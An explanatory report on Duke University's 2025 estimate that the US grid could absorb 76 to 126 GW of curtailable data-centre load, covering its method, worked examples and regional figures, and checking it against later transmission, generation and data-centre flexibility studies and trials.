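# Duke University's 2025 "Rethinking Load Growth" estimate: how much flexible data-centre demand the US grid could absorb

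## What the report estimated and how to reproduce the figure

In February 2025 four researchers at Duke University estimated that the existing US power system could take on 76 to 126 gigawatts (GW) of new demand, roughly 10% to 16% of the country's summer peak, if the new customers agreed to draw less electricity at times of peak demand (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Load Growth*). A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts (MW), about the output of one large nuclear reactor.

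Utilities have to match supply to demand at every moment, so they build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, usually in a heat wave or a cold snap. Many of the plants and lines stand idle the rest of the time. Engineers measure this with the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand and averages 53% in the regions the Duke group studied.

In the power industry, "load" means electricity demand, or a customer that draws it. A large load is a single very big customer, now often a data centre. Such a customer normally asks for firm service, which entitles it to full power at all times, even in the hour of the year when the grid is most strained. If the region has no spare capacity in that hour, the customer has to wait until more is built. *Large Load Reform*, by Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist, puts the wait at up to seven years in some regions, and "Rethinking Load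 Growth" cites utilities that quote seven to ten. Part of the delay comes from slow equipment deliveries. By mid-2024 a transformer took two to five years to arrive, compared with less than one in 2020.

A customer that cuts its demand at the peak might not need the new equipment, or might need it later, and so might connect sooner. It would accept a flexible connection, which lets the grid operator limit its power when the grid is short of capacity. In *Speed to Power*, a compendium from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Kahrl and Frick (2026) list 41 possible remedies for slow connections. One is non-firm transmission service for large loads, which they class with the structural changes that take longer to put in place.

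### The headline figures

Duke's Nicholas Institute published the report on 11 February 2025. Its lead author, Tyler Norris, was a doctoral student who had previously developed projects for an independent power producer. His co-authors were Tim Profeta and Dalia Patiño-Echeverri, who are on the Duke faculty, and Adam Cowie-Haskell, a graduate student. They described the result as a first-order estimate, and the Nicholas Institute's press release, *Three Key Takeaways* (2025), uses the same words.

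The study covers 22 balancing authorities, each of which matches supply and demand hour by hour in its region. Together they serve 95% of US peak load. The largest is PJM, which runs the grid in Washington, DC, and 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, including Virginia, which has a cluster of data centres.

Curtailment here means a temporary cut in the power a new customer draws from the grid. The customer might run its own generators or batteries, move or delay work, or compute less, and the calculation treats all of these alike. The curtailment rate is the energy cut in a year divided by the energy the new load would use at full power all year. For a given rate, "Rethinking Load Growth" estimates how much load each region could add without exceeding its past seasonal peaks, and calls this curtailment-enabled headroom. The total for the 22 regions is 76 GW at a rate of 0.25%, 98 GW at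 0.5%, 126 GW at 1% and 215 GW at 5%.

### The calculation

"Rethinking Load Growth" uses the US Energy Information Administration's hourly demand data for each region from 2016 to 2024. The data are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation, and the nine years include a good deal of extreme weather. To clean the data, the study filled gaps, corrected sudden spikes and replaced peaks that looked like reporting errors. It acknowledges that if some of those peaks were genuine, the method understates the headroom.

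For each region, Norris and colleagues set two thresholds, the highest summer demand and the highest winter demand across all nine years, and treat them as the most the system can serve in each season. The argument for this choice is that the region's planners did prepare for demand of about that size, and that they plan separately for summer and winter. However, a past peak shows only how much electricity people used, not how much the plants could have produced that day or which plants have closed since.

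Now add a new load of L gigawatts, constant in every hour. Write D for existing demand in an hour and T for the threshold that applies. Then

> curtailment in that hour = max(0, D + L − T)

If the total stays under the threshold, the new load runs undisturbed. If the total goes over, the new load gives up exactly the excess. Add up these amounts over a year and divide by L × 8,760, the energy the load would use if it ran at full power through all 8,760 hours:

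> curtailment rate for the year = (sum of hourly curtailment) ÷ (L × 8,760)

"Rethinking Load Growth" calculates this rate for each of the nine years, takes the average, and searches numerically for the L at which the average equals the chosen limit. Only one L satisfies this, because the rate rises as L grows. Averaging keeps one unusual year from determining the result, but it also means the rate can exceed the limit in a particular year, which matters to whoever runs the load.

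At a curtailment rate of zero, the formula gives zero headroom in every region, because demand equals the threshold in at least one hour of the record. In that hour D equals T, so the required cut is L, the entire new load. A customer that can cut only 30% of its demand therefore doesn't meet the terms of the calculation, however rarely the worst hour comes. If both thresholds are 1 GW too low, the calculated headroom is too low by slightly more than 1 GW.

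"Rethinking Load Growth" also contains a small arithmetic slip. It describes the 0.25% case as cutting 1,643 gigawatt-hours (GWh) out of 657,000 GWh, where one GWh is one gigawatt drawn for one hour. The 657,000 GWh total corresponds to 75 GW running all year, not 76 GW. The regional figures add up to 75.9 GW, which supports the headline figure of 76 GW.

### A worked example: energy and hours

In an invented example, a region has a threshold of 100 GW. Existing demand is 99 GW for 10 hours of the year, 95 GW for 30 hours, 92 GW for 60 hours and 89 GW for 80 hours. In all other hours it is 88 GW or less.

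| Existing demand | Hours a year | Cut per hour with 10 GW added | Energy cut | Cut per hour with 12 GW added | Energy cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99 GW | 10 | 9 GW | 90 GWh | 11 GW | 110 GWh |
| 95 GW | 30 | 5 GW | 150 GWh | 7 GW | 210 GWh |
| 92 GW | 60 | 2 GW | 120 GWh | 4 GW | 240 GWh |
| 89 GW | 80 | 0 | 0 | 1 GW | 80 GWh |
| Total | | | 360 GWh | | 640 GWh |

A 10 GW load could use 87,600 GWh in a year, so a cut of 360 GWh is a rate of 0.41%. A 12 GW load could use 105,120 GWh, so a cut of 640 GWh is a rate of 0.61%. The load that reaches a 0.5% limit is between these two, at about 11.2 GW.

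The 10 GW load faces some curtailment in 100 hours, or 1.1% of the year, and the 12 GW load in 180 hours, or 2.1%. These shares are well above the energy shares because each load loses only part of its power in most of those hours. The energy share equals the share of hours multiplied by the average fraction of the load cut in those hours.

The 0.25% curtailment rate is a share of the energy a load could use in a year, but people often confuse it with a share of time. The report's summary describes the rate as curtailment for 0.25% "of their maximum uptime", which sounds like time. The press release uses the same phrase, as does the news summary in Utility Dive, a trade publication, though that article also gives the correct hours. Read as time, 0.25% would be 22 hours a year, but the report's result is 85. Norris explained the intended meaning in a footnote to his evidence to Congress a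 month after the report (*Congressional Testimony of Tyler H. Norris of Duke University*, 2025). A 100 GW load could use 876,000 GWh in a year, and a 0.25% rate means cutting 2,190 GWh of it.

The next table shows the study's averages across the 22 regions. The hours with more than half the load cut were calculated by subtracting its published counts.

| Curtailment rate | New load, all regions | Hours a year with any cut | Hours with more than half the load cut | Average length of an event |
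| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 (1.0% of the year) | 12 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 (2.0%) | 22 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 (4.2%) | 43 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 (21%) | 204 | 4.5 hours |

At every curtailment rate, the average cut is about a quarter of the new load, so cuts occur in about four times as many hours as they would if the rate were a percentage of time.

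"Rethinking Load Growth" describes its curtailment rates as within the range that existing demand response programmes allow (programmes that pay or oblige customers to reduce demand on request). As examples, it cites two Californian utilities whose programmes limit interruptions to 180 hours a year, or ten events a month. The 0.5% case, at 177 hours, just fits the limit on hours, but the 1% case, which supplies the 126 GW at the top of the headline range, needs twice as many. Even the 0.5% case could exceed the monthly limit on events, because 177 hours in events of 2.1 hours comes to roughly 84 events a year, and in some regions nearly all of them fall in one season.

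The same annual percentage can also describe very different patterns of cuts. Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026), in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*, point out that 0.25% could be a single outage of 22 hours or 175 hours with an eighth of the load off, and a data centre would prepare for those in very different ways. The Duke report also gives the depth and duration of the cuts. On average, 88% of the hours with curtailment leave at least half the new load running, 60% leave at least three-quarters, and 29% leave at least nine-tenths. The other 12% of hours, when more than half the new load is off, are the hardest to manage. Johnson and colleagues, whose model gives annual energy figures close to Duke's, find cuts of over 90% in at least one hour in most regions.

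### Differences between regions

The national figure is the sum of 22 separate regional estimates, so it assumes that the new load in each region matches that region's headroom. PJM has the most headroom at each of the lower curtailment rates: 13.3 GW at 0.25%, 17.8 GW at 0.5% and 23.6 GW at 1%. At 0.5%, the next largest are MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and part of the South, with 14.8 GW; ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, with 10.0 GW; the Southwest Power Pool with 9.7 GW; and Southern Company with 7.7 GW.

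The ranking of regions by headroom can change with the curtailment rate. The Southwest Power Pool has more headroom than ERCOT at 0.25% (7.7 GW against 6.5 GW) but less at 1% (12.0 GW against 14.7 GW).

"Rethinking Load Growth" attributes the differences between regions mainly to load factor, which ranges from 43% to 61%. A region with a few sharp peaks has many hours with room for new load, while one with steadier demand is close to its limit more of the time. The load factor of the busiest season accounts for 86% of the variation in headroom as a share of peak at the 5% curtailment rate, but only 48% at the 0.5% rate. That makes sense, because at low rates headroom depends on the pattern of demand in the few hundred highest hours, which a seasonal average mostly hides.

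About 92% of California's curtailment falls in winter and 1% in summer, although its demand peaks in summer. This is because the formula sets a separate threshold for each season and limits winter demand to the past winter peak, which is much lower than the summer peak. Most of the plants that meet the summer peak are presumably still there in winter, so the method may be too strict for California.

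### Which way the errors run

Khanal, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Shift or curtail?*, describe the calculation as a measure of how much flexible load fits under present peaks. It doesn't show where on the network the flexibility is needed. Norris and colleagues at Duke acknowledge this, and their slides for a webinar on 19 February 2025 group the study's limitations by whether they would make the estimate too high or too low.

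Several omissions make the estimate too high. The largest is probably transmission, because a new load can keep a region under its total peak and still overload nearby lines. The method also ignores the operating limits of power plants, which take time to start, must often stay on or off for a minimum period, and can change output only so fast. Finally, it uses peak demand to identify the riskiest hours. Where solar and wind supply a large share of power, those hours may come after the peak, for instance when the sun has set, and a formula based only on demand will miss them. Later modelling studies have included some of these constraints.

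Other choices push the estimate down. Real loads vary, and one that isn't always at full power has less to cut. More importantly, the method doesn't count the reserve margin, which is the capacity planners hold above the peak they expect. Before the summer of 2026, for example, PJM expected a peak of about 156,400 MW and had 180,200 MW available, according to WDAD Radio (2026). The difference is larger than PJM's headroom at the 1% rate.

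Adding that difference to the estimate would be a mistake, though, because reserves exist to cover plant breakdowns, which often happen in the same weather that drives up demand. Hanson (2026) reports in *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors* that forced outages in PJM reached 18,100 MW on 2 July 2026 as demand neared its peak. PJM avoided blackouts with the help of about 6,100 MW of demand response. New load could use some of the margin in an ordinary year, but the amount can't be calculated from nameplate capacity.

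The assumption that the new load can cut its demand by any amount deserves more notice than it gets. Using a similar calculation, *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) estimates that the southern part of MISO could absorb 3.05 GW of new load if that load can switch off completely. That is 69% more than when the cuts follow a measured record of a data centre's workload.

The method has further weaknesses that "Rethinking Load Growth" does not list. What follows is inference. The nine-year average hides the worst year. A load with a curtailment rate of 0.3% in eight years and 2.1% in the ninth averages 0.5%, but in the ninth year it loses the equivalent of 184 hours at full power. An appendix plots every year separately, and a developer should check it before relying on the headline figure.

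The estimate is also weak in spring and autumn. "Rethinking Load Growth" applies the summer peak to April, May, September and October, and the winter peak to March and November. Plant owners take units down for maintenance in those months, so the formula may count offline capacity as available to new load. On 19 May 2026, with record heat and plants out of service, PJM imported over 5.5 GW at the evening peak, Energy Central reported. The formula would have compared demand that evening with the full summer threshold.

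Growth in firm load is the most serious of these weaknesses, because it uses up the same headroom. If ordinary firm demand in the invented region rises by 2 GW in every hour, the 10 GW flexible load has to give up 630 GWh a year instead of 360, and its curtailment rate rises from 0.41% to 0.72%. In the ten highest hours, demand exceeds the threshold by 1 GW even with the flexible load switched off. New capacity would restore the headroom, but flexible load was attractive because it could avoid or postpone building that capacity.

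Demand has already passed some of the report's thresholds. ERCOT set a winter record of 80,525 MW in February 2025, the month the report appeared, according to *Testimony of Mr. Pablo Vegas* (2025). PJM's metered summer peak rose from 152.6 GW in 2024 to 160.2 GW in 2025 and 162.2 GW in July 2026, according to Energy GPS's *PJM's Summer Search* (2026). Weather explains part of the rise, which also shows that PJM could serve more than its old peak, though with emergency measures. Still, a rise of almost 10 GW in two years is large compared with a headroom of 13.3 to 23.6 GW.

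Norris and colleagues warn against taking their result to mean that the country can meet its needs "without building new peaking capacity or expanding the grid". Norris repeated the warning to Congress, citing growth in other demand as one reason. He added that working out what generation and transmission new loads would require takes follow-up studies that drop the simplifying assumptions.

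## Checking the estimate against transmission lines and power plants

Spare capacity in a region is no use to a data centre if the lines to its site are already full. Georg Rute, who heads the grid-software firm Gridraven, raised this objection in February 2025, the month the Duke report came out. In Power Magazine's *Duke Researchers*, he said congestion could easily eliminate most of the potential.

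Rute gave no calculation, and the Duke formula can't settle the point. It uses regional totals, so it treats a gigawatt of demand beside a half-idle power station the same as a gigawatt at the end of an overloaded line. On the grid, power spreads over every available path, and one line can reach its limit while others nearby have spare capacity. Grid operators also have to leave enough spare capacity to withstand the sudden loss of any single line, transformer or generator.

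Suppose two lines, each able to carry 400 MW, feed a town that draws 300 MW at its peak and 150 MW most of the time. If one line fails, the other has to carry everything. A new data centre can therefore count on only 100 MW at the town's peak, though it could have 250 MW for most of the year. The region's total demand doesn't affect these limits, and the town may peak at different hours from the region.

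Engineers answer such questions with a power-flow study. Using a model of the actual network, they choose which plants run each hour and calculate the flow on every line. Then they remove lines and generators one at a time to see what overloads. Public studies of this kind are rare because utilities mostly keep the necessary data private.

### Six sites in one utility's territory

Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues (2025) did such a study in *Flexible Data Centers*, for six real sites in the territory of one unnamed PJM utility. Camus and encoord, which both supply grid-planning software, produced it with Princeton University's ZERO Lab. Google paid for it and reviewed it before publication.

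The team used the utility's planning model and a year of hourly measurements. It added a 500 MW data centre at each site in turn and recorded every hour when the grid could not safely deliver all the power. The sites have animal names to hide their locations.

| Site | Power available at all times | Hours a year with a cut | Largest cut | Longest event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koala | 326 MW | 7 | 109 MW | 4 hours |
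| Whale | 322 MW | 11 | 113 MW | 4 hours |
| Pony | 314 MW | 13 | 121 MW | 5 hours |
| Hare | 154 MW | 35 | 281 MW | 16 hours |
| Shark and Snake | 500 MW | 0 | none | none |

(The first and third figures for each constrained site add up to 435 MW because the modelled data centre never draws more than that.)

Rute was right that location matters. These sites all lie within about 125 miles of one another, and under a conventional connection Hare would get less than a third of the power it requested. But the shortages are brief. Even if Hare lost 281 MW in all 35 hours, the cut would be 0.22% of the energy a 500 MW load could use in a year, just below Duke's lowest curtailment rate. At Hare, all those hours fall between 21 and 23 January of the simulated year, so another winter could give a rather different figure.

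For generation, the study assumes that PJM has no surplus capacity, so all six sites are short of generation. The flexible part of each data centre would then face about 32 more hours of cuts a year, in two or three events of up to 16 hours, mostly in extreme weather. The total would be 32 to 67 hours a year, depending on the site.

The flexible connection deals only with the transmission lines. Each data centre must also bring enough accredited capacity to cover the part of its demand that gets firm service. Accredited capacity is the share of a plant's output that planners count on at times of greatest need. Koala needs 326 MW. On-site gas generators cost less per accredited megawatt, but the team used off-site low-carbon sources wherever developers could deliver them within about two years. These sources supply 158 MW, including 118 MW from solar farms, and on-site gas supplies the other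 168 MW. PJM credits solar with only about 6% of its rated output, so those 118 MW require 2,000 MW of panels, four times the data centre's own size in megawatts. Hare needs only 154 MW, because its lines can't deliver more firm power than that.

The study is therefore weak support for the Duke figure. About two-thirds of the load at Koala comes with new capacity, whereas the Duke calculation requires none. The modelling of the wider PJM system also gives the figure weak support. Each gigawatt of new firm demand adds $764 million a year to the cost of supply, and making a fifth of that demand interruptible saves $78 million, or about a tenth.

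The headline claim that flexible data centres can connect three to five years sooner also depends heavily on assumed construction times. Brancucci and colleagues assume two years to build a data centre and its on-site equipment, about five years to add ordinary generating capacity, and five to seven years for major transmission upgrades. The modelling shows that a site could operate before the new capacity and upgrades are built, but the time saved is the difference between these assumed times.

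The study's limitations section describes the work as a demonstration on selected sites and leaves open how several flexible data centres in one area would share the cuts. In an appendix test with a 700 MW data centre at all six sites at once, cuts due to transmission limits ranged from 4 to 166 hours a year, compared with 0 to 35 for a single 500 MW site. The test changed both the number and the size of the data centres, so it's unclear which mattered more. The team also couldn't say how often shortages of transmission and generation would coincide, because its generation model gave seasonal results.

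Rute's remedy was dynamic line rating, in which operators set each line's limit from current weather instead of fixed assumptions. Wind cools the wires, and he said a breeze of about 4 miles an hour can raise a line's capacity by 30%. When Brancucci and colleagues tried this in their model, Koala needed no cuts even at 700 MW, and Hare needed three hours of cuts. But they used ratings averaged over seven years of weather, which smooths out the windless hours when lines can carry the least power.

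Flexibility may help less with the largest projects. Le Xie of Harvard and colleagues tested loads of 1 and 2 GW on a synthetic grid about the size of Texas's and found that flexibility raised the number of workable sites by roughly 9% to 21%, according to the Salata Institute's *Making room for data centers without derailing the energy transition* (2026). The study is a proof of concept, but it suggests that many sites that can't support a gigawatt of firm load still couldn't if the load were flexible.

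### Whether PJM has enough power plants

The consultancy ICF has modelled generation for PJM as a whole. In a 2026 article, Muthiah and Parmar of ICF estimate that PJM can add 16.2 GW of accredited capacity, net of retirements, by 2030. That would support about 13.5 GW of new firm load, less than half of the roughly 30 GW of growth in PJM's own forecast. They say PJM could in theory take another 30 GW of flexible load on top of the 13.5 GW without further generation, if that load were cut for about 80 hours a year on average.

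The average doesn't show most of the risk. In most of ICF's scenarios, flexible customers are cut very little, but in extreme conditions they face 300 to 400 hours of cuts or more, before any cuts due to local lines. So a data centre can't plan for just 80 hours. It has to decide what it would do in a bad year or negotiate a cap on its cuts, which is what data-centre companies want. Utilities and consumer groups object that a cap would pass the remaining shortage to households and other businesses.

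ICF sells advice on these questions, and there is little public evidence for its numbers. The firm presents the PJM analysis in a webinar for registered viewers (Milligan, Katsigiannakis and colleagues, in *Unlock the power of data center load flexibility*), and the article gives neither the depth of the cuts nor the range of weather behind the average. The depth matters because 80 hours of cuts would mean a curtailment rate of 0.9% if all 30 GW switched off every time, but only 0.23% if the average cut were a quarter of the load, as in the Duke study.

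| Study | New load in PJM | Cuts | Power plants | Transmission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norris and colleagues | 13.3 to 23.6 GW, all flexible | 0.25% to 1% of energy | Enough to meet the highest past demand, 2016 to 2024 | Left out |
| Muthiah and Parmar | 13.5 GW firm, then 30 GW flexible | About 80 hours on average; 300 to 400 or more in extreme conditions | A 2030 fleet with 16.2 GW of added accredited capacity | Local limits left out |
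| Brancucci and colleagues | 500 MW at one site at a time, part firm and part flexible | 32 to 67 hours | The data centre brings accredited capacity for its firm part | One utility's real network |

Duke's and ICF's estimates for PJM rest on different assumptions, so ICF's higher figure in this table doesn't show that Duke's is too low. ICF adds new plants first and then calculates how much demand the larger fleet could carry. Duke keeps supply at the level of past peaks and assumes no growth in other demand. The Camus study can't be used to check the regional total, because it tests a few places on the network and requires new capacity at each.

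Whether PJM has a surplus depends on what counts as existing demand. In slides for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) webinar *Large Loads and Resource Adequacy for Transmission Operations & Planning* (2026), PJM engineer Patricio Rocha Garrido put PJM 1,416 MW short of its capacity requirement for the year from mid-2028. Without the 21,280 MW of large loads in the forecast, the same fleet would have a surplus of 18,590 MW. PJM therefore had considerable spare capacity, but data centres that expect firm service have already claimed it.

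### The national estimate, repeated

The November 2026 study by Johnson and colleagues comes closest to replicating the whole Duke estimate. They used a model that schedules the country's power plants, batteries and the transmission links between 16 regions hour by hour. The model keeps the fleet as it was in 2024 and places new load wherever it causes the fewest cuts. Curtailment is priced at $100,000 per megawatt-hour, so the model uses it only as a last resort.

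| New load (Duke / Johnson) | Energy cut (Duke / Johnson) | Hours with any cut | Hours with more than half the load cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 76 / 75 GW | 0.25% / 0.2% | 85 / 62 | 12 / 11 |
| 98 / 100 GW | 0.5% / 0.5% | 177 / 146 | 22 / 26 |
| 126 / 125 GW | 1% / 0.9% | 366 / 275 | 43 / 50 |

The agreement is striking for two such different methods, and it extends to the number of deep cuts. It is good evidence that Norris and colleagues calculated their estimate correctly and that modelling plant operations at this level of detail doesn't overturn it. It is weaker evidence that the capacity exists, because Johnson and colleagues also begin with a fleet that has no spare capacity at peak demand. Both studies therefore mainly measure how rarely demand comes near its maximum.

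Storage explains some of the difference at the low end. Johnson and colleagues find that 10 GW could connect without any cuts, about 90% of it in California, Texas and the southern Mountain states, because existing batteries there can shift their output into the hour when supply is tightest. The Duke formula uses only demand, so it leaves out this effect. At 50 GW the batteries can't shift any more output, and flexible loads face cuts in up to 20 hours a year.

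Location matters more than any other factor in the study. EPRI expects 49 GW of new data-centre demand between 2024 and 2030. Based on developers' announcements, about 13 GW of that would be in the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, compared with less than 4 GW in the model. With the announced 13 GW and no new plants, data centres in the region would lose about 2% of their energy, in more than 550 hours a year. If developers instead spread the 49 GW according to headroom, no region would lose more than 0.1%.

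For these reasons, Johnson and colleagues consider the often-quoted 100 GW about twice what is practical. Their model does serve 100 GW, so this is partly a judgement about how much disruption customers and the power system should tolerate. They describe even their own results as upper bounds. The model includes transmission between regions but not the individual lines within them, and it does not assess reliability probabilistically.

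In a probabilistic study, planners simulate many combinations of weather and plant breakdowns and count how often supply falls short. A common standard allows a shortage on one day in ten years. A new load fits if the system still meets that standard with the load connected and making its promised cuts. Unlike the Duke test, this method accounts for shortages that can occur well below peak demand if enough plants fail together.

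PJM's demand peaks in summer, but Rocha Garrido's figures show that winter accounts for about 60% of the expected days with a shortage and 90% of the expected energy shortfall in PJM's model for 2028/29. This is partly because large loads make extreme winter peaks more severe. The Duke method assumes that a region can always meet its past winter peak, even on a day when gas plants have frozen.

Two probabilistic studies cited by Brancucci and colleagues support the general idea. The consultancy E3 did one for the Southwest Power Pool, and GridLab and Telos Energy did the other for the Nevada utility NV Energy. Both find that demand response has a high capacity value even when operators can call on it for only a limited number of hours a year. However, each study estimates the value of flexibility in a single system, and neither gives a national total.

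No one appears to have repeated the national estimate with either a full network model or a probabilistic one. EPRI warns that screening methods cannot replace a probabilistic study, and notes that planners usually treat large loads as firm. EPRI's *A Proposed Framework to Assess Headroom for Integrating Data Centers* describes a probabilistic assessment followed by an hourly simulation of the network. EPRI planned to try this approach in five case studies in North America and Europe during 2026.

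### New plants, costs and emissions

In February 2026, Martin Ross and Jackson Ewing of Duke's Nicholas Institute instead estimated how much new generation flexible data centres could avoid over the next decade. Their model simulates building power plants as well as running them. The institute's *Key Takeaways* (2026) puts the savings in most scenarios at $40 billion to $150 billion and the reduction in new combined-cycle gas capacity at 10% to 50%.

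Latitude Media's *The long term grid impacts of data center flexibility* reports that how much less new gas capacity the US builds depends on how flexible data centres are. If they disconnect completely in the most expensive 1% or 2% of peak hours, the US builds up to 15% less, a reduction of about 12 GW. If a fifth of their demand is flexible throughout the year, it builds nearly 20% less, and if half is flexible, it builds nearly 50% less.

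The first of those scenarios is the closest to Duke's 2025 estimate. If 12 GW is 15% of the total, the model builds about 80 GW of new gas plants without flexibility and still builds nearly 70 GW with it. The modelled grid therefore needs new plants as well as flexible load, which is consistent with the warnings Norris attached to the original figure. Ross and Ewing use stylised scenarios, and the Nicholas Institute asks readers to treat the findings as "illustrative of broad trends".

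In their model, emissions fall in the long run because flexibility leads to fewer gas plants and more renewables, though they may rise in the short run. Researchers at MIT are less optimistic. *Flexible Data Centers and the Grid* (Knittel, Senga and Wang, 2025) models Texas, the Mid-Atlantic and the West in 2030, with data centres free to move part of their work by up to 24 hours. The peer-reviewed version, *Flexible data centers reduce power system costs but can increase emissions* (Senga, Wang and Knittel, 2026), keeps the main result and adds sensitivity tests.

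Flexibility lowers total system costs in all three regions, by about 5% in Texas and the Mid-Atlantic and 3% in the West when data centres are as flexible as the model allows. Emissions fall by 39% in Texas, where wind and solar supply more than half the power. They rise by 4% in the Mid-Atlantic, where moving work out of the evening peak gives coal plants steadier demand, and the remaining plants run at an average of 59% of capacity instead of 50%. Emissions also rise in the West according to the paper's text, but its table for full flexibility shows a 1.8% fall, so the western result seems too close to zero to rely on.

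The MIT study doesn't test reliability, and it assumes that rescheduling is free and that developers can build any amount of new capacity in time. It also models work that is rescheduled every day. A load that cuts back for 100 hours a year changes very little in the other 8,660, so its emissions depend mostly on which plants serve it during those hours. Johnson and colleagues are a better guide to that. If the 2024 fleet of power plants is frozen, existing coal and gas plants run more to serve new load, and the emissions per unit of added power exceed the grid's average. Allowing new plants lowers those emissions by up to 24%. It also holds down wholesale energy prices, which are 28% higher with the frozen fleet at 150 GW of new load.

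## Checking whether data centres can and will cut their demand

The Duke estimate assumes that new data centres will cut their demand on the grid whenever it is short of power, by computing less or by switching to their own generators or batteries. Those choices cost operators very different amounts, and much of the argument over the estimate comes from people who consider only computing less.

### Whether the computing can wait

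Norris and colleagues base their case for flexibility on AI training. Most data centres answer requests as they arrive, because users loading a web page won't wait hours for it. Training a model can take weeks and doesn't have to run at any particular hour, so an operator could in principle pause it at five o'clock and resume at eight. As data centres specialise in AI, the Duke group expects more of their work to be deferrable in this way.

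David Mytton, who writes about data centres and energy, argues in *If only data centers would participate in demand response* that expecting data centres to cut their demand ignores how the business works. He says operators build for constant uptime, and their customers write software on that assumption. Cloud companies prepare for the loss of a building by letting programs move to another one. However, the buildings have to be close together to keep delays short, so they probably share a section of the grid and would run short of power together. Moving the work to a distant region avoids that problem, but the operator has to pay for spare machines there and copy large datasets across the network.

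In a shared building, the owner would also have to agree with every tenant on who cuts power use and who gets the reward. "Rethinking Load Growth" acknowledges this difficulty. An operator can pause training by saving a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state, and resume from it later. Mytton doubts that large runs always restart cleanly and thinks the risk could outweigh the benefit.

Mytton does acknowledge that Google has managed to cut its data centres' power use. It has done so on winter evenings in five European countries, at daily summer peaks in Taiwan, and during extreme weather in parts of the US. Google had notice each time, and it controls both the buildings and the software. This may be a bigger exception than Mytton suggests, since companies like Google are building many of the largest new sites.

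The energy think tank Ember estimates that only about 3% of the world's data-centre capacity will be able to shift its demand by 2030 (*Data centre flexibility is drawing attention*, press release, October 2026). It expects about 87% of capacity to be running cloud services, company IT and AI inference (using a trained model to answer requests), which all have to respond immediately, and the other 13% to be used for AI training. If all the work that can shift is in training, only about a quarter of training capacity can shift. In seven of the nine markets Ember examined, shifting would lower peak demand by less than 0.6%.

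This estimate is rough because data on how data centres operate are scarce, and Ember's *Data centres for grids* takes its assumptions from existing literature. MIT Climate Policy Center's *Data Centers and the Grid* (2026) uses a very different assumption, that 60% of the workload can be moved by up to 12 hours, and neither figure is a measurement. Ember's is also a global average over old and new sites, whereas the Duke estimate concerns new US load. According to EcoPortal's *La autogeneración de energía en centros de datos reducirá un 2 %* (2026), Ember finds that shifting work at two planned Texas campuses with a combined capacity of 5.6 GW could reduce demand on the grid by 0.55 GW, or about 10% of that capacity.

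### Generators and batteries

Even if the 3% is exactly right, it doesn't limit the Duke estimate, which also counts using on-site power as curtailment. Ember estimates that switching to on-site generation at the same two Texas campuses could take 2.7 GW off the grid, almost five times as much as shifting work. Agora Energiewende (2026), another think tank, also counts backup power such as batteries, and finds that 120 hours of flexible operation a year would save Europe 4 GW of peak capacity.

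Enchanted Rock's *Future of Load Growth* gives an example from the Duke report. The company, which sells on-site generators, worked with Microsoft on a gas plant for a data centre in San Jose. The plant supplies the site until the utility connection is ready and then becomes its flexible backup.

Relying on generators changes what the estimate means, because the existing grid could then carry the new load only with the help of a very large fleet of new private generators and batteries. If no computing stops, 76 GW of new load needs roughly 76 GW of its own supply for the worst hours. Data centres normally install backup power anyway, so much of this equipment might not be an extra expense.

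Batteries alone would cover many of the cuts, since they typically run for two to four hours and the average cut in the Duke study lasts 1.7 to 2.5 hours at the headline rates. The 16-hour cut at one site in the Camus study would be too long for them.

Most backup generators burn diesel, and air-quality permits usually restrict how long they can run outside a blackout. A permit allowing 100 hours a year, for example, would cover the 85 hours of Duke's 0.25% case but not the 366 hours of the 1% case. However, the average cut is only about a quarter of the load, so a site with many generators could run them in turn. Each would then run for about 88 hours a year even in the 1% case, which would comply with the permit only if the limit applies to each engine rather than to the whole site.

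Generators that supply 1% or less of a data centre's energy add little to its yearly carbon emissions. Their fumes are a bigger problem locally, particularly on hot days when the air is already polluted.

Developers, however, are also planning many gas plants that would run all year. In Texas alone, they have announced 40 GW of on-site generation for data centres, according to EcoPortal's *Ember señala que solo el 3 % de la capacidad* (2026). BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) estimates that building and running every gas plant announced for US data centres would add emissions equal to 10% of the US power sector's 2025 total. Many of these plants are meant to be temporary, but it may still make financial sense to keep running them after the data centres connect to the grid.

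Forecasts differ on how many data centres will use on-site power. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that it will supply well over half of new US data centres from 2028. Tim Hade of Voltus, a demand response company, calls that timeline a fantasy in Latitude Media's *A major fault line runs through the data center debate*, and expects flexible load to matter more over the next three to five years. Both forecasts favour the forecasters' own businesses to some degree.

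### The trials in Phoenix and London

Emerald AI, a start-up that sells software for controlling data-centre demand, has tested the software on working AI hardware in two trials, both part of EPRI's DCFlex initiative.

| | Phoenix, May 2025 | London, December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 256 AI chips, about 100 kW at full power | 96 newer AI chips, 130 kW |
| Deepest cut | 25% | 40% |
| Longest cut | 3 hours at 25% in the two main tests | 10 hours at 10% |
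| Work | Training, fine-tuning and inference | Fine-tuning |
| Effect on the work | Every job stayed within its permitted slowdown, up to 50% for the most flexible | Top-priority jobs ran at 98.8% of normal performance in the ten-hour test |
| Partners | Emerald AI, Oracle, Nvidia, Salt River Project, EPRI | Emerald AI, Nebius, Nvidia, National Grid, EPRI |

Two local utilities required a computing cluster in Phoenix to cut its power use by a quarter when demand on the grid peaked, hold that level for three hours, and return to normal without a surge. The software managing the cluster could lower the power limit on each chip, pause jobs, or give a job fewer chips. Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025) report in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* that the cluster met its target in all 33 experiments.

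Colangelo and colleagues report that they maintained the quality of service, by which they mean that no job slowed by more than its limit. They sorted jobs into four classes, which allowed average speed to fall by 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% over three to six hours. They set these limits with industry partners, and no paying customer had to accept them.

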